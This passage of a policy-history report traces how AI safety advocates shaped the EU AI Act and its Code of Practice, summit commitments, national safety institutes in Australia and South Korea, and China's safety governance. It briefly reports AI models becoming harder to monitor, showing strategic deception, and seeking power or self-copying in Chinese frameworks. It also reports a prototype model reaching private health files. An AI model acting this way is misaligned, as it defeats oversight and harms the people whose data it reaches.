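The Future Society has the best claim to have influenced the structure of the rules. It published its tiers about three weeks before the press reported that negotiators were considering something similar, and both versions separated the most capable models from the rest. But others were drawing similar distinctions. Parliament had already created several classes in June, Microsoft also wanted duties limited to the top models, and the White House was preparing its own computation threshold at the same time. FLI's clearest success came in 2022, when it helped keep developers' duties on the agenda. Its demands for certification and customer checks failed.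 That outcome suited Microsoft and Google, which both opposed mandatory outside assessment.

The safety faction's concerns are most visible in the Act's preamble. Recital 110, which explains what systemic risk may include, mentions chemical and biological weapons, models that copy themselves and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The last phrase also appears in the Bletchley Declaration, issued a month before the deal. Without safety groups, the EU would very probably still have regulated general-purpose models after ChatGPT, with duties on transparency, copyright and perhaps discrimination, but the law would have been less likely to mention loss of control.

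Some legal scholars regard the result as a break with the Act's original design. Kutterer (2024), in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, described the change as a move from "high" to "systemic" risk and asked whether it still fitted the risk-based proposal. *Truly risk-based regulation of artificial intelligence* (2024) judged the new category inconsistent with a risk-based approach. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* is more favourable. It describes a shift from reacting to harm towards anticipating it, but questions whether the rules are enforceable and democratically legitimate. The criticism of the new category has some force, because the computation used to train a model is a poor predictor of how people will use it. But a developer can reduce some dangers, such as a model's knowledge of weapons, much more easily before release than thousands of users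 can afterwards.

### Was a law in progress the decisive opportunity?

When ChatGPT drew attention to AI in London, Washington and Brussels, only Brussels already had a comprehensive AI law halfway through the legislature. British ministers would have had to write a bill and find parliamentary time for it, and the American licensing proposal never reached a vote. European safety groups only needed amendments to a bill that most legislators already intended to pass. By November 2023, their opponents could not remove the upper tier without risking the entire Act.

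In September 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to win compensation. The directive had not reached final negotiations when European politics turned towards competitiveness, and in February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal. Governments had other doubts about the directive, so timing only partly explains its withdrawal. Still, if rules for general-purpose models had first been proposed in 2024, they would probably have met the same resistance.

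The size of the EU's market also helped. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, points out that few developers will want to miss out on it. Sam Altman said in May 2023 that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply, then withdrew the threat. With a legislature used to regulating technology and a market that companies would not abandon, the EU might eventually have passed a law even without the 2021 draft, but the draft allowed it to pass one before the political mood changed.

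Opponents can also amend an open legislative text. FLI used the process to bring in duties for developers, but Meta used it to propose replacement wording for dozens of provisions, and three governments had the chance to block the result. This history fits well with Zito's finding that experts do best in the EU before anyone knows the costs. The principle that developers should have duties entered the text in 2022 with little public attention, and most of the conflict came after companies had products to protect.

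### The Code of Practice

The Act describes the duties for systemic-risk models only briefly, and a code of practice sets out how to meet them. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in another way that they comply with the Act. Independent experts drafted the code between late 2024 and July 2025, with comments from hundreds of companies, researchers and civil society groups.

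Three people chaired the work on the safety and security chapter: Yoshua Bengio, who also led the international scientific report agreed at Bletchley; Matthias Samwald, an AI researcher at the Medical University of Vienna; and Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch MEP. Their vice-chairs included Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had advised the British technology department in 2023, and Markus Anderljung of GovAI. The safety faction had better access at this stage than at any earlier one because several people close to it were drafting the chapter.

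Companies also had access, and Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* argues that the largest technology firms used it to weaken the code. The report quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". Developers also wanted the Commission to raise the 10^25 threshold, but it did not.

The third draft, in March 2025, made the largest changes. It reduced the risks that every signatory had to assess to four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It moved large-scale discrimination, which had been on the first draft's main list, to an optional one, and gave companies more room to avoid outside evaluation. The final text, published on 10 July 2025, kept the four risks and required signatories to look for others, including risks to fundamental rights. It also included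 a weaker form of the outside assessment that FLI had earlier demanded. Companies must use independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified.

Critics of the safety faction can cite these changes as one of their better examples. Digital rights groups had joined FLI in 2022 in pushing for the Act to cover developers, and three years later the detailed duties reflected FLI's priorities more than theirs. But the drafters had to interpret a systemic-risk tier that Parliament and governments had agreed in 2023, and companies had their own reasons to resist assessing discrimination. The rights groups had also won most of what they wanted in the Act's rules on high-risk uses.

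Twenty-six companies had signed the code by 1 August 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Mistral and Aleph Alpha also signed, less than two years after their governments had tried to keep binding rules out of the Act. Meta refused, xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter, and no major Chinese developer joined. Several signatories already had internal policies like those the code describes, so signing may not have changed much for them. The code did give those policies a common form, and legislators in California later borrowed from European practice.

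### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not punish violations for another year. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand technical documents, evaluate models, order corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Neither the British institute nor its American counterpart has comparable powers.

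A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk uses to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. These rules were the core of the Act in 2021, but they will now apply later than the rules for general-purpose models, which barely featured in the first draft. The Omnibus also addressed a present harm by banning, from December 2026, systems that generate sexual images without consent.

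The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. In the first, the office asked developers about security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, reportedly confirmed that some makers of the most advanced models received these requests. The second set went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

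The requests' legal force is less certain. Mondaq dates them to 29 August and describes such requests as legally binding. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, gives the date as 24 August and their title as "Simple request for information", though he thought them less simple than that suggests. A company risks a fine for misleading answers, and the office can itself evaluate the model if the answers are insufficient.

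People from the early campaign now advise the Act's enforcers. The Act created a Scientific Panel, which can warn the AI Office about dangerous models but has only an advisory role. It has 60 independent experts, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, signed the Cambridge submission of August 2021, and its vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, worked on The Future Society's tiered proposal.

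In the autumn the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their recent safety incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. This is influence on enforcement, though at an early stage. The incidents may explain the questions better than lobbying does, but without the Act the Commission would have had to rely on the companies' goodwill for answers.

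By late November the Commission had asked questions but had not publicly begun an evaluation or imposed a restriction or fine under these rules. That month The Future Society and two other groups, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote to EU leaders with two MEPs and researchers including Stuart Russell, asking for every enforcement step up to and including fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to become able to check companies' claims about training computation and test results, because the strictest duties still depend on what developers report about themselves.

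## Summits and safety institutes, 2023 to 2026: what international forums changed at home

Few governments could do what the EU did, because few have a market that AI companies would be very reluctant to lose. In a country such as Australia or Canada, a safety faction has little influence over the leading laboratories and often not much over its own ministers. International meetings can strengthen it in four ways. Local experts gain standing when foreign governments take their subject seriously. Ministers and companies feel pressure to have something to announce by the date of a summit. Once one government has founded a new kind of body, others can easily copy it. And a government that stays away or breaks a promise risks embarrassment in front of its allies.

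### From safety to impact

Britain and South Korea held the follow-up to the Bletchley summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. Sixteen companies promised to identify, assess and manage the risks of their most advanced models. They included the main American laboratories, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, Zhipu AI of China, Mistral of France and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. Before the next summit, in Paris, each was to publish a safety framework stating the point at which a severe risk would become intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that point. But each company chose its own thresholds, and nobody could penalise it for ignoring them.

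The deadline had a visible effect. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before Seoul, but Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI had not. Those four all released theirs in the first half of February 2025, within days of the Paris summit on 10 and 11 February, though xAI's was only a draft. The shared timing is hard to explain without the deadline. Some other signatories missed it. Governments did worse than the companies. At Seoul, a large group of ministers had agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks in time for Paris, but the Paris statement contained none.

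By then the subject of the summits was changing. The full title of the Seoul Declaration already included the words "safe, innovative and inclusive AI" (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024). France called its meeting the AI Action Summit, and President Emmanuel Macron used it to announce €109 billion of planned investment in French AI.

JD Vance gave the Paris summit's best-known speech three weeks after becoming American vice-president. He declined to discuss AI safety, argued that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and criticised European technology law. He said that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. In Washington in 2023, critics on the left had raised the same suspicion about licensing.

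France had chosen the summit's name and most of its programme in 2024, while Biden was still president, so Vance did not cause the change of subject. France's motives were much the same as when it resisted binding rules for foundation models in 2023. India, which co-chaired the Paris meeting, wanted to discuss development and access to computing power, and some critics of Bletchley had also asked for a broader agenda and a wider range of countries. Vance did make it possible for governments to lose interest in safety at very little risk, whereas until January 2025 they had risked disappointing Washington.

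India held the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and made "safe and trusted AI" one of seven themes. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) describes the global agenda shifting from safety towards the spread of AI, its adoption and its benefits for development. When India released the summit's declaration, 86 countries and two international organisations supported it, but it contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91.

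The United States endorsed the declaration, after refusing to sign in Paris. Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* reports that the US delegation had warned against centralised global control of AI. China also endorsed the declaration, and the list of endorsers published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, includes Iran. The declaration promised only voluntary principles, and a text that all three countries could accept was unlikely to restrict any of them.

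Leading AI companies and several Indian firms also accepted two voluntary commitments in New Delhi, one on sharing data about how people use AI and the other on testing systems in more languages. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) classes both as safety commitments, but they were much milder than the promise at Seoul to withhold a dangerous model. Stuart Russell, who has campaigned for binding rules since before Bletchley, called the outcome "not completely inconsequential" in Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* and urged countries to turn the voluntary agreements into law.

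Switzerland will host the following summit in 2027, according to IAPP's *Notes from the AI Governance Center*. The United Nations has also set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI governance. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) argues that the UN process should add the accountability mechanisms that the New Delhi Declaration lacks. Far more countries belong to the UN than attended the Bletchley summit, which makes agreement on catastrophic risk even harder.

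### A scientific report and a network of institutes

Two products of the early summits kept their focus on risk for longer. One was the scientific report promised at Bletchley, which became the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues published an interim version for Seoul, a full one in January 2025 and a second edition in February 2026, each shortly before a summit.

About 100 experts worked on the 2025 edition, with an advisory panel from 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. Rachovitsa thinks the organisers designed this process carefully to build scientific and political consensus. The report covers malicious uses of AI, malfunctions such as bias and loss of control, and systemic risks such as job losses and market concentration, but it doesn't recommend policies.

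The report is useful to a national AI safety group mainly because ministers cannot easily dismiss it as the opinion of a foreign pressure group. Australia, for example, had a seat on the report's advisory panel from the start, and its Department of Industry, Science and Resources gave the seat to Bronwyn Fox, chief scientist of the national research agency CSIRO. In July 2026 Andrew Charlton, Australia's assistant minister for technology, told a Sydney audience that, according to the report's new edition, evidence was appearing for risks once considered theoretical. He called human control the "defining question" of AI safety (Charlton, *AI Safety Forum*).

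*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) says that Chinese experts gained standing from Bletchley in a comparable way. It adds that Beijing probably backed China's counterpart to the institutes mainly to take part in global discussions. Expert standing has clear limits, since every government in New Delhi could read the second edition and they still agreed on nothing concrete.

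The network of safety institutes grew out of a statement of intent that ten countries and the EU signed in Seoul. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* describes its purpose as making the technical work of publicly backed institutes compatible. Members first met as a network in San Francisco in November 2024. They have since run joint tests, including one on how models behave in different languages and another on whether AI agents leak data or assist fraud.

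American interest in the network soon faded. The United States did not take part in the second and third joint testing exercises, and together with Britain it proposed a new name for the network, which the other members at first refused. The director of South Korea's institute, when asked about the two countries' new policies, replied that "safety risks don't suddenly disappear". Around the end of 2025 the members adopted a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the joint testing continued.

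### Seven institutes compared

| Country | Founded or announced | Money or staff | Main work | Loss of control in scope? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | February 2024 | A few dozen staff | Testing guides and standards | Not a stated priority |
| Singapore | May 2024, from a university centre | S$50 million for the original centre | Testing methods and research | Partly, in research |
| South Korea | November 2024 | About 30 staff planned | Evaluation, research and policy advice | Yes, named at the launch |
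| Canada | November 2024 | C$50 million over five years | Carrying out and funding research | Yes, in research on alignment |
| France | January 2025 | No separate budget at the launch | Coordinating existing state bodies | Not named at the launch |
| India | January 2025 | About 200 million rupees for the wider safety programme | University research on bias, deepfakes and privacy | Not among the first themes |
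| Australia | November 2025 | A$29.8 million over four years | Monitoring, testing and advice to regulators | Yes |

All of the seven governments except Japan founded or announced their institutes within two weeks of a summit or a meeting of the network. There were six such meetings between Bletchley and the end of 2025, and the weeks around them make up less than a quarter of that period, so chance is unlikely to explain the timing. The meetings clearly affected when governments acted, but they may have had less effect on whether governments acted, since a minister who has already decided to found an institute will look for a suitable occasion to announce it.

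Governments could easily copy the safety institute model because it was loosely defined. Singer and colleagues note that Britain and the United States created new organisations, while Canada, France and India brought existing ones together. Some institutes deal mostly with privacy, bias or harmful content, and others with catastrophic risk. A government could therefore take the name and a seat at international meetings without adopting the safety faction's main concern. India did roughly that, but the description fits South Korea and Canada less well.

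### Australia's unkept promise

Advocates' influence is easier to check in Australia, where their demands, the ministers' reasons and part of the officials' internal advice are public. In July 2023 Australians for AI Safety (2023), a campaign by local researchers and organisations, published a letter asking the government to consider longer-term risks in global agreements and to support more safety research at universities. Supporters also sent more than 70 submissions to a government consultation. When Australia signed the Bletchley Declaration that November, one of the organisers, Alexander Saeri, wrote that he would "like to think" this work had made a difference, but there is little reason to think it did, since 27 other countries signed the same text.

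The demand became more specific once campaigners could cite foreign institutes. In 2024, more than 40 experts called for an Australian institute in a submission to a Senate inquiry, according to Australian Manufacturing's *AI experts urge creation of National AI Safety Institute*. Greg Sadler, the campaign's spokesman, testified. Australians for AI Safety's *AI Experts Call for National Safety Institute* named six countries that had already moved to create one. Journal of Cyber Policy's *AI Leaders Call for Safety Commitments Ahead of the Federal Election* reports that David Pocock, an independent senator, recommended an institute, but neither major party took a position.

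Before Australia's May 2025 election, the campaign asked for an AI safety institute and an AI Act with mandatory guardrails for high-risk systems. *Australians for AI Safety launches new election campaign* describes a scorecard of candidates' positions and a tool for writing to candidates who had not replied. The organisers put the chance of a hung parliament at about 40 per cent and hoped one would give independents leverage, but Labor won a large majority.

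Their best argument was that Australia had promised to create an institute and had not done so. *As tensions grow, an Australian AI safety institute is a no-brainer*, published in The Strategist in 2025, said Australia was the only signatory of the Seoul Declaration that had not met this commitment. This was a generous reading of the declaration, which supported efforts to create or expand safety institutes, research programmes or other relevant bodies, so a well-funded university programme might have been enough. Germany and Italy had also signed and had no national institutes, so the claim holds only if the EU's AI Office counts for both. But Australia was a founding member of the international network of safety institutes. Its officials met representatives of eight other members in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, when Australia still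 had no institute.

On 25 November 2025 the government accepted the advocates' reading. Charlton told reporters that Australia had committed at Seoul to founding an institute and was now doing so. His senior minister, Ayres, gave the same reason in *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute* (2025). Officials had similarly advised ministers in private that the announcement would reaffirm Australia's commitment to international cooperation as a signatory of the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris texts, according to briefs released under freedom of information law (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2026).

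The press release for the general public, *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* (Ayres and Charlton, 2025), did not mention Seoul. It discussed productivity, consumer rights, sexual deepfakes and public confidence in AI. The Seoul promise seems to have mattered more to officials, journalists and advocates than to voters.

Union pressure is one rival explanation for the institute. ACTU's *Unions welcome new AI Safety Institute* (2025) records that the union movement had campaigned for a government-wide response to AI, mainly over jobs, workers' rights and the use of workers' creative work. Labor has close ties to the unions, and Ayres is a former union official. The unions' influence is hard to separate from the safety faction's because the two had begun to work together. Good Ancestors, the advocacy group that Sadler runs, counts unions, churches, animal advocates and youth groups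 among its allies. However, a general response to AI at work would not have needed a laboratory for testing frontier models, and that part of the institute looks much more like the faction's proposal.

Another explanation is that the government needed something to offer in place of a law. In September 2024 an earlier industry minister had proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI. A week after announcing the institute, the government published a National AI Plan without them. In the plan's *Keep Australians safe* section, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources states that existing laws will remain the foundation for dealing with AI risks. Officials had described the institute to ministers as "a key element" of this approach. The institute was one of the safety faction's two election demands, and granting it may have made it easier for the government to refuse the other.

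Good Ancestors had modest funding. Open Philanthropy's *Good Ancestors Policy* lists two grants worth $582,000 over two years, and the British institute paid for some of the group's research on new AI risks. Sadler had spent 15 years in the public service. By its own account, the group met elected officials about ten times as often after a year, and it briefed Australian delegates to international forums. It keeps some of its evidence private, so outsiders cannot check how much these meetings achieved. It seems fairest to conclude that the summit produced a promise ministers were slow to keep, and that the advocates made it awkward for them to ignore. Without either, Australia might have expanded an existing research programme instead.

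The institute is small, with a budget of about US$5 million a year, half that of its American counterpart. It is a branch of the industry department and, according to an internal brief of February 2026, "has no statutory powers" and is not an enforcement body. Even so, it began testing frontier models with technical partners in its first month and has signed agreements with the British and Canadian institutes. It is also working with CSIRO on how people can oversee highly capable systems. Paul Salmon, its lead researcher on safety science, signed the campaign's letter before the election.

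### Does an institute lead to binding rules?

South Korea seems to be good evidence that international summits change domestic AI policy. President Yoon Suk Yeol announced an AI safety institute at the Seoul summit, and it opened on 27 November 2024. A month later the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act by 260 votes out of 264, although it had impeached Yoon twelve days before.

The Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI, and have further duties when they use AI in "high-impact" areas such as health care and hiring. Developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, and must monitor and respond to safety incidents. The government set this threshold by decree, along with other conditions, so few models, if any, qualified at the start. The largest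 fine is 30 million won (roughly US$20,000), and officials promised not to impose fines for at least a year. The Act also gives the institute a legal basis, which its British and American counterparts lack.

The institute could not have caused South Korea's AI law, because legislators had been drafting AI bills since 2020 and the Assembly's science committee approved the merged bill on 26 November 2024, the day before the institute opened. The EU's AI Act is a better explanation, since it also combines duties for sensitive uses with duties for models above a compute threshold. Much of the Korean law promotes the AI industry, which helps explain the nearly unanimous vote. The summit may have added some urgency, because South Korea would have looked odd without a law after hosting it. South Korea therefore has rules, but a local safety faction contributed little to them, and serious enforcement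 has yet to begin.

Other countries have also set up AI safety institutes without adopting strict national rules. Canada opened its institute in November 2024, and two months later its AI bill died when Parliament's session ended. Japan passed an AI law in 2025 that sets no penalties. Singapore and India have relied mostly on voluntary guidance. France is subject to strict rules for frontier models, but these are EU rules that would apply without a French institute. The institutes do give governments staff who understand the subject, and ministers can point to them when asked what they are doing about it.

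### Advice for an unreceptive government

After the Paris summit, safety advocates had to decide what to do when governments had lost interest. Jess Whittlestone had advised the British technology department before the Bletchley summit and had seen ministers' attention rise and fall. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone recommended three approaches and thought different organisations should pursue them at the same time.

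Advocates can try to increase political interest by persuading decision-makers directly or by raising public concern. She thought this reasonable but limited, because better information will not move everyone. They can also accept the current level of interest and look for policies that reduce AI risk while serving another purpose. Her examples were defensive technologies, such as AI that speeds up vaccine development; government teams that monitor AI capabilities, which also help with economic planning and national security; and preparation for crises such as a cyberattack on infrastructure. She insisted that the other purpose be genuine and not a disguise for a safety policy. She also suggested preparing blueprints for laws that have no chance of passing now, so that they are ready if an incident makes them politically possible.

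Her advice to serve other aims describes fairly well how the institutes survived, but it has a drawback she does not discuss. None of her examples would oblige an AI company to do anything, which is probably one reason governments find them acceptable. A faction that proposes only what ministers already want is likely to get institutes and research programmes but wait a long time for duties that cost companies money.

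Events in Australia have since tested her advice on preparing for an incident. In his July 2026 speech, Charlton compared unaligned AI with aircraft that lack airworthiness certificates, but he still promised an institute that would work with regulators "without being a regulator itself". The title of Weatherall (2026) begins *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* and goes on to call for more ambition. Four months later, the government proposed a regulator.

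Ministers had since learned that a prototype OpenAI model had got into private files on an Australian health statistics portal in June. OpenAI did not warn the government until September, when it wrote to a general inbox that staff check once a day. On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a new safety regulator, mandatory reporting of AI security breaches and independent evaluation of frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that the government plans "significant penalties".

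The institute had been at work for about seven months and may have helped officials design the measures, but the break-in explains the timing much better. It also helped that binding safeguards were a familiar idea in Canberra. The government had proposed some in 2024, and the safety campaign had kept asking for them after ministers lost interest. Albanese called Australia "a first mover", although the EU and South Korea already had binding rules for the largest models and his own proposals were not yet law.

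## China, 2018 to 2026: experts with foreign standing and access to the state

Chinese researchers who fear a catastrophe from AI cannot score election candidates or publicly remind ministers of an unkept promise, as Australian campaigners could. The Communist Party limits political debate, and an independent group that openly attacked government policy would not last long. China's safety faction therefore consists mainly of a few senior figures whom the state already trusted. Since the late 2010s, they have told Chinese officials about dangers that worried foreign scientists and shown those scientists that people in China shared their concerns.

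### Four people with two assets each

Singer and colleagues give the fullest account of this faction, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign policy think tank. They single out four people who each have a reputation abroad and access to China's leadership.

| Person | Standing abroad | Channel to the state |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao, computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing | China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing | Received a public letter of praise from President Xi Jinping; runs a course that has trained founders of leading AI companies |
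| Xue Lan, policy scholar at Tsinghua | Dean of a master's programme with about 80 per cent foreign students | Advises the State Council, China's cabinet; chaired an expert committee linked to the science ministry |
| Fu Ying, head of a security studies centre at Tsinghua | Has led long-running talks on AI with American think tanks | Former vice minister of foreign affairs |
| Zeng Yi, professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences | Served on the UN's advisory body on AI and briefed the Security Council | Sits on a national committee on AI governance; directs Beijing's municipal AI safety institute |

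Foreign standing and access to the state are each more useful when combined with the other. An expert with both can tell the leadership what other governments are planning, and can speak for China at meetings where a diplomat would be less welcome. A scientist known only abroad has nobody in government to persuade, and a well-connected official without foreign contacts has little to report that the ministries don't already know.

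Yao has been the most outspoken. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024 he said that humans had found a way to create a far more powerful species, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". He said this at an official conference, which suggests that the party does not forbid talk of extinction. Yao is also a main convener of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, in which Chinese and Western scientists issue joint warnings about existential risk. Xue signed two of the first three.

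### How a scholar's idea becomes a rule

Academics often carry policy ideas to China's leaders, but they work inside the political system. University presidents are generally party officials, who keep research in line with national goals. Tsinghua has trained much of the country's technical elite and has had foreign partners since its founding, so it is not surprising that three of the four experts work there.

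Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, traced the contents of finished rules back to their sources. He describes four layers in the process. An event or a new technology creates a problem, and Xi's priorities and party ideology determine how officials understand it. Scholars, journalists and companies then argue about solutions, and ministries write the text. Ideas can move back and forth between the layers. Reports by academics and journalists on the dangerous schedules of food delivery riders, for example, led to protections for workers in the 2021 regulation on recommendation algorithms. The technology company Tencent got regulators to replace the alarming word "deepfakes" with "deep synthesis".

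Xi seems to have left the details of these rules to others. Sheehan could often trace provisions to think tanks or academics, and thought that debate was unusually open because the subject was technical and no ministry yet had interests to defend. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which controls online content, wrote most of the early drafts and borrowed experts from institutes attached to other ministries. Sheehan's cases show that experts in China can reach the people who write rules, but they all concern present harms, so they don't show that warnings about catastrophic risk have reached those people.

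Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, is the closest Chinese equivalent of the non-profits that campaigned in London and Brussels. It convenes discussions on AI safety in China, and one of its staff, Kwan Yee Ng, helped to write the International AI Safety Report. The group gains influence by working with state-backed laboratories and by explaining Chinese research to foreign experts and foreign research to Chinese experts, rather than by lobbying against the government.

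### From a speech in 2018 to a panel in 2024

In 2018 Xi said that China must ensure AI was "safe, reliable, and controllable". A year later Fu led work on AI principles with much the same aim. In September 2021 the expert committee that Xue chaired published ethical norms for AI, including a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control".

Xue plainly had access in this case, and the norms express one of the safety faction's central ideas. But Xi had used the word "controllable" three years earlier, which makes the norms weaker evidence of influence. The experts may have only worked out what Xi's term should mean, without persuading anyone. Even that helped them, because a scholar who wants to discuss loss of control in China can now quote official language.

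The norms were also only advisory. The binding rules of those years dealt with what the party calls content security, which means that AI must not spread material that threatens the party's control of information. These rules covered recommendation algorithms in 2021, deepfakes in 2022 and generative AI in 2023.

The faction gained influence abroad in 2023. Zeng and other Chinese academics and industry leaders signed the one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI that the Center for AI Safety published in May. In October, several of China's best-known AI scientists joined Western colleagues in calling for coordinated global action to prevent "uncontrolled frontier AI development". China then sent delegates to the Bletchley summit, where Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes, and endorsed the summit's declaration.

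As far as Singer and colleagues could tell, nobody in China publicly proposed a similar body until June 2024. That month the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-backed research centre, held a panel on AI safety at its annual conference. Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, raised the idea, and several Chinese panellists welcomed it.

A month later the Third Plenum, a meeting at which party leaders set economic and social policy for the next five years, called for "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system". It placed this goal among major public safety issues such as pandemics and cybersecurity, but did not settle which dangers of AI it meant. The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security, and the official explanation mentioned employment, privacy and the norms of international relations, so the wording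 is less clearly a victory for the faction than it sounds. A senior official from Jiangsu province went further in the party newspaper People's Daily, calling for research on "frontier safety technology" and the controllability of general-purpose models.

Several groups then tried to become China's AI safety institute. New organisations appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, as did websites claiming to represent the national body. Zeng had announced a Chinese AI Safety Network in June, and in September he showed an audience at the United Nations a slide about a national research network resembling an AI safety institute. The government confirmed nothing for months.

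### An institute for foreign partners

In February 2025, Xue's institute at Tsinghua co-hosted a side event at the Paris summit, where Fu presented the new China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) as China's counterpart to the safety institutes of other countries. In its founding document, the association asked governments and scientists to agree on "red lines" and to set early warning thresholds for AI systems that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans".

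CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research bodies under the industry ministry. At its launch it had no visible staff, research team or budget of its own, and no role in testing models. Its listed address and telephone number were at Tsinghua, and its website was only in English. The word "safety" comes before "development" in its English name but after it in the Chinese one.

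The design let the government avoid choosing among the rival bidders, most of whom could join, and gave it a representative in international discussions without creating a supervisor for its own companies. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a follow-up article by the same three researchers, notes that the plenum had called for a supervision system, but the result was mainly a platform for talking to foreigners. It also reports that an official of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's economic planning agency, confirmed that CnAISDA had government backing.

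Foreign partners have been cautious too. In March 2025 the United States put the Beijing Academy on its Entity List, which bars American organisations from trading with it or transferring technology to it. Scientists are still allowed to meet, but few Americans will want to risk breaking the rules by accident.

Singer and colleagues drew on dozens of interviews and on hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents. These sources are good evidence for the order of events and for who knew whom. They are weaker evidence for what the leadership thought, because people who helped build a network have reason to describe it as their achievement, and few outsiders can check their accounts with senior officials. The researchers were unsure which ministry had sponsored CnAISDA when they published. They call its creation a significant victory for the policy entrepreneurs, though they attribute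 the government's support mainly to diplomacy.

### Seventeen companies make a promise

In December 2024 an industry alliance published safety commitments signed by 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. The alliance works under the guidance of the industry ministry and belongs to one of the research bodies in CnAISDA. AI Frontiers found that the commitments closely mirrored promises companies had made in Seoul seven months earlier, which is strong evidence that an international text shaped a domestic one.

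The promises have had little visible effect. The alliance reissued them in July 2025 under CnAISDA's name, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks, but DeepSeek did not sign again. The scheme was voluntary, so nobody could require it to sign. By then its R1 model had made it China's most celebrated AI company, and its founder had met Xi. AI Frontiers also reported that none of the three Chinese companies that had by then accepted the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them.

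In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing the risks of frontier models, together with tests of Chinese and foreign systems. The tests covered dangers that Chinese evaluators had mostly not tested for, including strategic deception and help with biological or chemical weapons. The laboratory ran them with software developed by Britain's AI Security Institute. Jack Clark of Anthropic noted that both the methods and the choice of risks had come close to British and American practice. However, no Chinese law requires developers to act on such results.

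### Loss of control in official texts

Two months after CnAISDA's launch, the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, held its second collective study session on AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Singer and colleagues thought the experts might be influencing the leadership. The timing is consistent with this, but DeepSeek's success in January had given the leaders an equally good reason to study AI that spring.

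Lower-level documents are more specific. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces the idea through several of them.

| Date | Text | What it says about control | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Ethical norms | AI must always stay under human control | Advice |
| September 2024 | AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 | Future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control | Advice |
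| September 2025 | Framework 2.0 | A sudden leap in intelligence could come first; preventing loss of control becomes a principle | Advice |
| May 2026 | Policy on AI agents | Names "operational loss of control" as a security risk | Guidelines with duties for developers |
| September 2026 | Framework 3.0 | AI has begun to show signs of improving itself | Advice that regulators may use as a benchmark |
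| In preparation | National standard for agent safety | Still being drafted | Mandatory once adopted |

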